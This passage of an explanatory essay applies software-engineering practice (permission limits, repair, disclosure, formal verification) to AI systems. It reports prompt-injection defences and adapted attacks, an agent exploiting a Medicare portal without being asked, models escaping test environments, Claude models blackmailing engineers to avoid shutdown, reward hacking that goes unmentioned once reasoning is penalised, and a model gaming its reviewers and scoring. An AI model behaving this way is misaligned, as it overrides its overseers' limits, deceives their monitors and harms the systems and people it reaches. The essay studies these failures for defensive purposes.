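| Fixing bugs | Category and locations in the code | 98.9% → 0% | 68.3% → 45.0% |

The agent performs just as well with the defence when the developer can say in advance what the agent needs to know. A meeting can only happen in one of the week's time slots, so a list of slots loses almost nothing. A bug report explains in words what went wrong and what should have happened. A list of locations leaves most of that out, so the bug-fixing agent succeeded about a third less often. Jacob and colleagues also had to test many versions of the form before they found one that worked this well.

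The zeros in the table follow from the design, so they will not rise as attackers find better wordings, but they apply only to injected instructions. Someone can still post fake reviews that earn a bad product high scores, or write a bug report that sends the agent to the wrong file. The bug-fixing design also assumes that the code is trustworthy. The privileged model works on the code directly, so if an attacker planted an instruction in a code comment, the model might read it.

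### Testing the limits against an attacker who knows them

Narisetty and colleagues worried that most defences that work outside the model had been tested only on fixed lists of attacks, the practice that had made the earlier defences look so good. They therefore tested Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of permissions, using both standard attacks and one they wrote with Progent in mind. The agent, a small open model called Qwen2.5-7B, worked on tasks in banking, workplace chat and office administration. They ran the test three times.

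Progent reduced the average success rate of the standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. The adapted attack did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under the standard attacks from 45.2% to 27.1%, a drop of about two-fifths. Each task took about 15 times as many model calls.

The averages combine very different results for the three kinds of work. In banking, Progent cut successful attacks from 19.0% to 1.9% without reducing the number of tasks completed. In office administration, no attack succeeded even without Progent, yet using it cut the share of tasks completed from 56.3% to 28.5%. A company could avoid much of this loss by using strict controls only where an agent can do serious damage.

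This is weak evidence that the defence withstands a determined attacker. Narisetty and colleagues, whose company builds such security tools, tested Progent with a weak agent and one type of adapted attack. They suspect that the changes they made to the attack to get past Progent also made the agent less likely to obey it. Unlike CaMeL, the version of Progent they tested uses a language model to write the list of permissions, and the model can extend the list during a task. Ordinary code enforces the list, but an attacker who fools the model may not need to get past the code.

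### Why limits on permissions carry over further

In the selection diagram for an AI agent, an S-node points into the actions that the agent requests, but not into the mechanism that blocks forbidden ones, because the same operating system does that for any program. The effect of the limits then has the same form as in the example of the treatment that works through cholesterol. Let a stand for the action that the agent requests:

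`P*(harm|do(limits)) = Σ_a P(harm|do(limits), a) P*(a|limits)`

If an action can do harm only when the software carries it out, forbidding that action makes the first factor zero, however often the agent requests it. Engineers need new data only about the permitted actions, and they can set an upper limit on the harm before they have that data.

If the refund company lets its agent pay out up to £20 per conversation and requires staff to approve anything more, the agent can lose at most £20,000 in 1,000 conversations, even if attackers fool it every time. If they fool it in a fifth of the conversations, it can lose at most £4,000. The company cannot learn from experience with conventional programs which figure is closer to the truth, but it can rely on the £20,000 maximum because ordinary code enforces the £20 limit. Nobody can calculate a maximum loss from the 8.8% success rate of attacks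 against a trained defence, because a new attack might succeed far more often.

The limits also work regardless of why the agent makes a bad request. Training against prompt injection assumes that the user is honest and that a stranger's text is the problem. The approval rule works just as well if the user is dishonest, or if the model misunderstood the question or picked up an unwanted goal in training.

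### Permissions that are too broad

Enforcing an agent's permissions is useful only if the permissions are narrow. In the security agencies' firewall scenario, the software enforced the agent's permissions correctly, but those permissions included an action that installing patches did not require.

Setting narrow permissions requires knowing what a task will involve. This is easy for an agent that arranges meetings but hard for a general assistant, which may need files, email and a web browser in the same afternoon. Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. An assistant has good reasons to read confidential files and to send email, but an agent that can do both can leak the files.

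Designers can have the system ask the user to approve unusual actions. But people who see too many requests start to approve them without reading, and an attacker can write text that makes a harmful action look routine. Asking rarely helps, as does having ordinary software display a payment's actual recipient and amount instead of the model's description.

### The Medicare portal

Permission limits also depend on the agent being unable to break the software that enforces them. That was a fairly safe assumption for a conventional script, which does only what its programmer wrote. An agent that can find flaws in ordinary code may get past limits that would have stopped the script. The same enforcing code now has to withstand requests that nobody sent before, just as Ariane 4's software had to handle a new trajectory on Ariane 5.

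An incident in June 2026 shows how this can happen without an attacker. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from documents the Australian government released in November. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. On 19 June the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

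OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, that the agent had found a way to run instructions on the server through the portal's public interface, without an account or password. The agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or other personal information.

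The government said the agent had hacked the portal and accessed public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Others doubted the word "hacked". Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, found that the site's archived code had directed visitors to an address that required no login, so the agent might simply have followed the site's directions. But OpenAI's email, which became public later, describes the agent creating files on the server, which a visitor looking up statistics does not normally do. Neither side had released the agent's activity logs when Martin wrote, so outsiders could not check exactly what it did.

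According to OpenAI, the portal had failed to keep instructions apart from data, the problem that parameterised queries solve for databases. A public interface for requesting statistics had accepted text that the server then executed. The established lesson about separating the two applied in full because the portal was conventional software.

Restricting the agent would have been difficult because it needed to visit public websites for its research, and a rule that allowed it to consult official health statistics might well have allowed the portal. Software that checks only which site an agent visits cannot distinguish a harmless query from one that exploits a flaw. Limiting the agent to pages that a separate program had already downloaded would have prevented the breach, but the agent could not then have used any site that requires a query.

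OpenAI's models entered another system besides the portal that summer. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate warned about a test in which a combination of OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had accessed Hugging Face, a platform that AI researchers use to share models and data. The test was designed to measure the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, so it is weak evidence of how often an agent will attempt one during ordinary work. But it does show that engineers can no longer assume an agent lacks the ability.

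Security engineers have long had a standard for software that enforces limits, the "reference monitor" that James Anderson described in 1972. It must check every request, resist tampering, and be small enough for people to verify. All three requirements matter more when the component being limited can search for flaws. A small program that approves or refuses payments is far easier to examine, or even prove correct, than an operating system with millions of lines of code. The payment program should also run where the agent cannot change its settings, because the security agencies warn that agents may bypass their operators' instructions.

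These precautions protect only the systems that engineers have rebuilt this way, and an agent with internet access can reach many others. The weakness in the Medicare portal was still there when Services Australia confirmed it in September, almost three months after the agent found it.

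## Finding a fault, fixing it and sharing the fix

A flaw like the one in the Medicare portal is usually easy to repair once the people who run the software hear about it. Programmers follow a well-established routine:

1. Someone reports the fault, privately if attackers could exploit it.
2. A programmer reproduces it, which means finding steps that make it happen every time.
3. She finds the instructions responsible.
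4. She changes them.
5. She adds a regression test, which repeats the failing case on every later version.
6. The company sends the corrected code (the patch) to everyone who uses the program. If the fault was a security flaw, it also publishes a description under a standard reference number, so that users know what to install and why.

This process works for conventional software because the cause of a fault usually lies in a few lines of code, changing those lines leaves most of the program unaffected, and anyone can repeat the test and get the same result. Developers of language models cannot count on any of these conditions when the fault is in the weights.

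### What repair achieves in ordinary software

Programmers often get repairs wrong. In 2011, Zuoning Yin and colleagues sampled fixes for faults discovered after release in four large operating systems, and found that at least 15% to 24% of the fixes were incorrect.

Even so, imperfect repair can make software much safer. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, calculated how many failures a fault can cause before engineers get rid of it. If they find and remove it after any given failure with probability p, it causes 1/p failures on average. For N dangerous faults, the expected number of failures is therefore at most:

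`N / p`

This limit doesn't depend on how often the program fails, as long as nobody uses the program while the engineers repair it. A rare fault takes longer to cause its failures, but it doesn't cause more of them.

In Bishop's invented example, an aircraft system has one dangerous fault, p is 0.1, and one dangerous failure in 1,000 leads to an accident. The airlines should expect ten failures and 0.01 accidents over the life of the fleet. If the aircraft keep flying during three months of repairs, both figures roughly double. The accident rate then averages at most about 1.3 per billion hours, compared with 100 per billion if nobody fixes the fault. Repair can bring a system close to a target that no feasible amount of testing could confirm. But regulators do not accept this argument, and the first passengers face a higher risk than the average.

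Bishop assumes that repairs introduce no new faults. Suppose instead that each successful repair introduces q equally dangerous faults on average. The limit becomes:

`N / (p × (1 − q))`

If q is 0.2, the number of failures rises by only a quarter. As q approaches 1, the number of failures grows without limit, because each repair creates almost as much work as it removes. Nobody knows q for language models, so developers have to measure the side effects of repairs to find out whether repeated repair makes a model safer.

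### The same steps for a chatbot

Suppose the refund chatbot promises a customer her money back on a personalised mug, although the company's terms don't allow it. Her complaint serves as the fault report. But when an engineer replays the conversation, the chatbot may answer correctly, because its answers vary from one run to the next. He replays it 100 times and gets the wrong answer 12 times.

This makes the repair harder to check. Even if the engineer's change improves nothing, there is a 4% chance of getting 25 correct answers in a row (`0.88^25`). A run of 300 correct answers would be enough to put the failure rate below 1%, but only for this customer's wording.

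Finding the cause is even harder. The engineer can read the chatbot's written instructions and any documents it used. If these are correct, the fault probably comes from the weights, and even reading the training data may not explain it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model (one with harmful tendencies its developers did not want) write sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. The second model could still become misaligned, although a person checking its training data would have seen only harmless-looking numbers.

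The engineer has three ways to repair the chatbot:

- He can add a sentence about personalised goods to its instructions. This takes minutes, but the chatbot may not always follow the sentence.
- He can have ordinary code check every promised refund against the terms. This repair is as reliable as any other change to code, but it leaves the chatbot's tendency to make such promises in place.
- He can train the model further on correct answers, which may change how it answers other questions.

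Sending out the repair is easier than for most conventional software. The chatbot runs on the company's own servers, so every customer gets the new version with their next message, without installing anything.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that a little extra training on one task can change a model's behavior far outside that task. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further, on a small dataset of 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with code that had a security hole and no warning. Afterwards the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

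*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts a control experiment in which Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, and most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared. This suggests that the original model misbehaved broadly because it had learned something about the kind of assistant that gives an unsuspecting user bad code, and not only how to write the code.

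The effect isn't limited to programming. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in fields such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, the model told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme or counterfeit money. Correct advice on the same subjects had no such effect. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice, and a person checking the data is more likely to miss subtle errors.

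These experiments show that training can change a model's behaviour on subjects the training examples don't cover. They give no reason to expect that an ordinary repair will make a chatbot malicious, because a company repairing one trains it on good answers. A programmer who edits the delivery charge can check which other parts of the program use that line, but an engineer who trains a model on refund questions has no list of the behaviours that might change, and so has to look for side effects in conversations about anything.

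One explanation for the breadth, which *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) attributes to Soligo and colleagues, is that a broad change is easier to make through training than a narrow one. Making an assistant careless or hostile in general may take a smaller adjustment than making it hostile only about code.

Researchers disagree about how easily developers can avoid the problem. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), models had on average learned 93% of the coding task before any misalignment appeared. That average comes from only seven training runs. In five of them, stopping at that point would have avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the skill. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different training schedules and found no strong run that behaved better overall while learning the task equally well. They also found that a model's internal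 activity before fine-tuning helped to predict which of its answers would become worse. If that holds up, developers could use it to decide where to look for side effects.

### Repairs that pass the test

Emergent misalignment seemed easy to repair at first. Wang and colleagues found that training a misaligned model on 200 good examples was enough to stop it misbehaving in their tests.

Those tests now look too narrow. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models passed the standard tests, but even after all 10,000 examples they still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the insecure code training data, for instance by asking for the answer as a Python string.

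In a second experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were ordinary dishes without fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer when asked how to make a quick buck, but it did so 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. It also gave no misaligned answers to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when "fishing trip" replaced "road trip". The model would have passed a regression test that used only the first wording of each question.

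Mixing good data with bad gave similar results. When insecure code made up 20% of the training data, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% on the standard questions but reached 22.3% when the instructions asked for a Python string. Dubiński and colleagues still consider such repairs worthwhile, because they often remove the misbehaviour from ordinary conversations and make it rarer in other conversations. Their experiments were small and artificial, but a developer who repairs a model this way should still test it on prompts that resemble whatever caused the fault, which is difficult if nobody knows the cause.

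Anthropic had a similar experience with its own models. In fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers who were about to shut them down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe several attempts to fix this in *Teaching Claude Why*. They first trained a model on about 10,000 scenarios much like those in the test, in which the assistant always resisted the temptation to misbehave. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the training responses also included the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

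In their most efficient dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice, which is nothing like the test. Training on it improved the model about as much as the largest set of test-like scenarios did, with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did better in a broader assessment of its behaviour. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

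Programmers routinely use the same failing case to guide a repair and to check it. But if developers train an AI model on cases like the failing one, it may then pass the test only because it has learned those cases or recognises the test. Developers therefore need to keep some tests out of training, and to make these differ from the reported failure in more than wording.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

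An update to GPT-4o that OpenAI later withdrew is one of the best-documented cases of a fault in a widely used model. The company released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025, when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through its checks. Developers had tested several changes separately, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and each had looked beneficial. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

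Changes to ordinary code can also be harmless on their own but cause a fault together. A programmer can switch them off one at a time and see when the fault disappears. To do the same with changes to training, developers have to train a new model for each combination, and three changes make eight combinations. A week after the release, OpenAI could say only that each change "may have played a part".

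The checks before release had failed in different ways:

- The automated tests gave good results, but none of those that decided on release measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some expert testers thought that its behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and did not identify the problem as sycophancy.

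OpenAI released the update because of the users' reaction, and later called this "the wrong call". The trial was a weak check because it measured success partly by thumbs-up ratings, which the model's training had just started to reward. The account does not spell out this reason. The same mistake could therefore occur in both training and testing, much as two programs can fail on the same input.

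Everything that worked afterwards came from conventional practice. OpenAI watched early use for two days and saw that something was wrong. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the model's written instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It could do this because it had kept the old weights. It didn't need to understand the fault first, which matters when understanding may take months.

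The company then added sycophancy to the tests that a model must pass before release. It also promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when users' ratings are good, and to announce small updates as well as large ones. Willison (2025), a software developer, compared the company's account to a good report on a service outage. The practice of writing such reports carries over to AI almost unchanged, since a company can record what it knew and when without being able to explain the model's weights. But a test for sycophancy will not catch other faults that nobody has thought to measure.

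### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

A repair can also damage the means of detecting the fault. Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check for reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut such as making a program pass its tests without doing the job. Developers try to reduce reward hacking by giving a model lower scores when they catch it.

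In October 2026, Dragan and Popa described, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, a training run at Google in which such a penalty had accidentally been applied to the written reasoning as well. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working. But the report also found that features of the model's solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, and that the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

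If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, silent shortcuts became about four times as common:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |

On this estimate, the number of shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by only about a tenth. Most of the fall in hacking-related terms would then come from a change in how the model wrote about its shortcuts.

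Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was hidden from whatever set the penalty. In that run, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning, so the effect may be weaker in other companies' models.

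Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Following that rule depends on ordinary software. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company had also accidentally trained on models' reasoning in some runs. Engineers traced this to several misconfigurations in the training code and added technical safeguards. They could find and correct the settings as they would in other software, but this does not remove what a model has already learned from the faulty training.

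### Editing the cause inside the model

If developers could find the part of a network that causes a fault, they might be able to repair the fault without retraining the network. Kevin Meng and colleagues showed in 2022 that a small, calculated change to the weights can replace a single fact, for example making a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Roi Cohen and colleagues found in 2023 that such edits often fail to update related facts. If developers edited a chatbot to shorten the refund period to 14 days, it might state the new period correctly but still calculate a customer's deadline from the old one.

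Wang and colleagues looked for the cause of emergent misalignment. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity down into a large number of "features", each of which tends to respond to a particular kind of text. Their search had four steps:

1. Run the model on the same questions before and after the harmful training, and record how active each feature is.
2. From 2.1 million features, pick the 1,000 whose activity increased most.
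3. Strengthen each of these artificially in the original model, and see whether the model misbehaves. Then weaken the most promising ones in the misaligned model, and see whether it improves.
4. Read the texts that activate the features with the greatest effect, to work out what they represent.

Ten features stood out, and the strongest responded to toxic characters. Weakening it suppressed misbehaviour in models that had become misaligned after training on quite different subjects. This is the closest thing so far to finding the faulty line of code. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the approach on four models with published weights. Weakening single features brought misaligned models back almost to their original rate of misbehaviour.

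They also traced the features to web pages, many of them stories about villains and domination. But training a model on those pages did not reliably make it misaligned, so the text that a feature responds to may not be the data that caused the fault.

Weakening a feature in this way leaves the weights unchanged. Software has to adjust the network's activity each time the model runs, so the repair lasts only while that software is in place. Too strong an adjustment also makes the model's answers less coherent. Wang and colleagues limited the strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. That rate is acceptable in an experiment but would be far too high for a refund chatbot.

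Permanent edits have done worse. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identified a small set of directions in the network's activity that four kinds of harmful training had in common. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but editing the weights after the harmful training left the misaligned disposition in place. Blocking the change as it happens therefore looks more promising than undoing it later, but it requires developers to suspect the problem before they train. Repairs by retraining have passed standard tests while leaving a fault behind, so developers should also test blocking and weight edits on prompts that resemble the harmful data.

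### Repairing the training process

A developer who can't repair a model's weights can often repair the training process that produced them. Much of a model's later training takes place in "environments", which are tasks with ordinary code that scores the model's attempts. If that code awards points for a shortcut, an engineer can read the code and correct it.

In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview had started writing notes to "the reviewer" during training, even when nobody had mentioned one. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward for honesty. The company went back to a copy of the model from three days earlier, changed the environments and resumed training. This is much like restoring an earlier version of a program, and it discards whatever the model has learned since then, good or bad. Going back works only if someone notices the fault soon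 enough. With an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic did not detect the tendency to cheat until late in training.

By April, faults were appearing faster than people could deal with them, and Anthropic stopped all changes to its environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments and put these back into use only after repairing and reviewing them again. Some faulty environments still got through, partly because reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

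Anthropic also tested whether such faults cause serious misbehaviour. It deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating, then placed it in simulated security exercises. The model tried to break out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' simulated systems and interfered with its own scoring. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. The experiment is similar to reproducing a bug in code, although it shows only that the 80 environments together did harm. Anthropic does not think cheating explains all of its models' faults. At AISI, Golechha, Black and Bloom studied an earlier finding of this kind in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They published their code and some of their models so other researchers can repeat the work.

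### Telling others about a flaw

Outsiders who find a security flaw in ordinary software usually follow a practice called coordinated disclosure. They tell the maker privately, allow time for a repair (90 days is common) and then publish the details. Users get the patch before most attackers learn about the flaw, and the deadline gives the maker a reason not to delay.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed a version of this for AI: a standard form for reporting flaws, legal protection for researchers who look for them in good faith, and a shared system for passing reports on to everyone affected. Sharing reports matters more for AI than for most software, because a wording that gets around the safeguards on one company's model often works on others. SB 53, a California law from the same year, requires developers of the most advanced models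 to report critical incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

Reporting channels transfer easily to AI because someone can describe harmful behaviour without knowing its cause. However, a report about a model needs more detail, including the model's version, its instructions, the number of attempts and how many failed. Without these, the developer may try the prompt once, get a good answer and close the report.

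The deadline for publishing a flaw is harder to transfer to AI. It depends on the maker being able to finish a repair, after which publication does little harm to those who install it. If retraining a model blocks the published prompt but not variations of it, publication may help attackers for much longer. But if the flaw stays secret, companies that use the model can't protect themselves. One compromise is to publish the kind of failure and its approximate rate at once, and to give the exact prompts only to developers and trusted testers.

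Developers also have to find out whom a fault has already affected. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of Claude's security exercises. It found and reported three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the search had missed some records, including those of a fourth incident from January. The company then scanned 481 million records, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no others as serious. It notified everyone affected. Because its audits before release had given no warning, it also added tests for this behaviour, including an exercise with no legitimate solution. These are effectively regression tests, and they share the weakness of checking for behaviour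 that developers have already seen.

Outside investigators can check such an account only as far as the developer lets them. The evaluation group METR (2026) planned a two-day visit to OpenAI's offices to study the Hugging Face incident, but returned twice in August because the records it had received were incomplete and it still had questions about how OpenAI had put the data together. OpenAI then supplied a fuller set of records, which METR says greatly strengthened its report.

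All these repairs depend on the developer still controlling the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for everyone within a day, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. If it has published the weights, anyone who downloaded them can keep using the faulty version, so the company can only offer a better one and explain why people should switch.

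## Proving that a system meets its specification

Testing and repair deal with faults one at a time and cannot show that none remain. Formal verification is an attempt to show this by proving mathematically that, on every possible input, a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program must and must not do. Engineers have done this for some small but important pieces of conventional software. They can also prove some properties of neural networks, but nobody knows how to write the specification that a general-purpose assistant would need.

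### The seL4 kernel

An operating system's kernel controls the hardware and keeps programs out of each other's memory, so a single fault there can defeat every other protection on the machine. seL4 is an unusually small kernel. Trustworthy Systems, the Australian research group behind it, counted 8,700 lines of C code and had verified 7,500 of them.

Klein, in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, describes the proof, which took three main steps:

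1. The team wrote a specification in mathematical logic, stating what each kernel operation should do.
2. They wrote a more detailed design, close to the C code, and proved that the specification allows everything the design can do.
3. They translated the C code into the same logic, using an exact definition of what C instructions do, and proved that the design allows everything the code can do.

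With `⊆` meaning "is contained in", the result is:

`behaviours of the code ⊆ behaviours of the design ⊆ behaviours the specification allows`

Proving that an operating system kernel meets its specification rules out whole classes of fault, such as buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. The proof does not show that the kernel is "secure" in general, because nobody can prove a property without first defining it.

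The proof also rests on assumptions, listed in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. The hardware must work correctly, and no other device may overwrite the kernel's memory. The proof doesn't cover about 340 lines of low-level assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code, so it assumes they are correct. A separate proof about keeping secrets doesn't cover timing leaks, where an attacker learns something from how long an operation takes. Engineers have to check all this in other ways, but a short list of specific assumptions is much easier to check than thousands of lines of code.

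The project took about 25 person-years, 12 of them on the kernel itself and most of the rest on tools. The proof was 200,000 lines long. Counting only the work on the kernel, verification cost nearly $350 per line of code. Klein thought this was a good price for critical systems, since a demanding security evaluation reportedly cost $1,000 per line and arguably gave less assurance. But he did not think it was feasible to prove that systems with millions of lines of code were fully correct.

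There is some direct evidence that such proofs work, and few other assurance practices have evidence as good. The seL4 project cites a study of CompCert, a verified compiler that translates C into machine instructions. Researchers used six years of processor time trying to make it produce wrong code and failed, though they succeeded with every other compiler they tested. In *Safeguarded AI*, a 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann adds that verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter.

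Proofs like seL4's depend on three conditions:

- Someone has written a specification.
- The program has an exact meaning, so that mathematicians can reason about what it will do.
- A small, trusted program can check the proof. Nobody then has to read 200,000 lines or trust the people who wrote them.

### Proving something about a network

A trained neural network meets the second condition because its weights determine exactly what arithmetic it performs, even though people cannot read its purpose from them. We can therefore treat the network as a very long formula and prove things about it.

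Suppose that a tiny network controls a unit that heats or cools a room. Its input, x, is the number of degrees by which the room is above or below the target, and lies between −2 and 2. The network calculates two intermediate numbers and adds them to get the unit's power in kilowatts:

`a = max(0, x)`

`b = max(0, −x)`

`power = a + b`

The specification is that the power must never exceed 3 kilowatts. A tester could try thousands of temperatures but not all of them. A verifier works with ranges instead:

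1. Since x lies between −2 and 2, a lies between 0 and 2, and so does b.
2. The power therefore lies between 0 and 4. This settles nothing, because the calculation overlooks the fact that a and b cannot both be 2.
3. The verifier splits the inputs into two ranges. When x is between 0 and 2, b is always 0, so the power is at most 2.
4. When x is between −2 and 0, a is always 0, so the power is again at most 2.

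The two ranges cover every input, so the power never exceeds 2 kilowatts and the network meets its specification.

Splitting takes much more computation in larger networks. Each unit like a or b can be either zero or positive, so 300 units have up to 2^300 combinations, or about 10^90. Practical verifiers calculate tighter ranges so that they have to split far fewer cases.

### The 2026 verification competition

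Researchers compare these tools in a yearly competition. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In 2026, eleven teams entered 13 tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe 30 sets of problems, including these:

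| What the network does | Number of parameters | What the verifier tries to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Steers a simulated drone | 275 | The drone remains stable within a given region |
| Classifies sentences | 4,000 | Every point in a region gets the same label |
| Advises aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | The advice meets set conditions for given ranges of flight data |
| Classifies images with a small transformer | 68,000–76,000 | A tiny change to every pixel does not change the label |
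| Classifies images with an older design | 138 million | Changes to one or more pixels do not change the label |

The winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Verifying the collision-avoidance networks once took from seconds to days per problem, and some attempts never finished, but the organisers now allow just under two minutes.

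Large language models are also transformers, but they have billions of parameters. The transformers in the table have only two or three layers because their designers made them small enough to verify. There are difficulties besides size. Another problem set includes an image classifier trained to make verification easier. It classified about 57% of ordinary test images correctly, but the verifier could prove for only 35% that it would stay correct if each pixel's brightness changed by up to about 3% of the full range.

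The other two conditions hold less firmly here than they did for seL4. Because computers round numbers, a network can give slightly different outputs on different machines, so the organisers had to fix the exact software they would use to judge borderline cases. They also don't yet require a tool to produce a proof that a small checker could verify, which matters because verifiers have bugs too. The organisers recorded one incorrect or incomplete answer from the winner and 94 from the tool in fourth place.

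The sentence classifier comes closest to the concerns people have about chatbots. One version recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. Researchers reworded each question in many ways, used a language model to turn each wording into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around the results. A verifier can prove that the classifier recognises every point in the box as such a question. Developers care about every wording with the same meaning, but one that nobody tried may lie outside the box. The proof also does not cover the language model that produced the numbers.

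### No formula for "does no harm"

A company can state precisely that its refund agent must never pay a customer more than she spent, but it can't define harmful advice with the same precision. Recommending a common painkiller helps most people but may endanger someone with kidney disease. The words are the same in both cases, so no formula based only on the text can distinguish them.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) favours formal guarantees but discusses the difficulty of specifying harm. If harm depends on consequences, the specification needs a very detailed description of the world. Developers could instead forbid advice that the model believes is harmful, but they would need a reliable way to extract its beliefs from its weights. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

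A measurable substitute for the intended property, such as the number of complaints, is easier to define but can stop reflecting that property once a system optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. This could happen with a chatbot trained to set off fewer alarms. A proof that a second network never flags the chatbot's answers would have the same weakness.

Even if a verifier were fast enough to analyse every weight of a large language model, someone would still have to decide what to prove.

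### A proposal for guaranteed safety

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of the most dangerous systems to provide quantitative guarantees, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear power plants must. Their proposal has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, including what nobody knows for certain.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
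- A verifier shows that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

For example, an AI might plan how to balance a power grid. The world model would describe how electricity flows and how far demand might rise. The specification might require the chance of overloading a line to stay below one in a million. The verifier checks each plan before the grid carries it out, so nobody has to understand the AI that produced it. If the check fails, a simpler controller takes over.

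Such a guarantee is only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple calculation. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee covering n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least:

`(1 − ε)^n`

When ε is 0.1%, this gives about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Guarantees are therefore easier to defend when they cover short periods, after which the system has to pass another check or shut down.

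The examples in the proposal vary widely in how precise their specifications could be. An AI that translates programs from one language to another must produce a program that does the same thing as the original. That can be complicated to define in full, but programmers know roughly what it involves. The stated requirement for a medical AI is to diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatment. This describes what patients want, but most of the work of expressing it mathematically still has to be done.

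### What critics dispute

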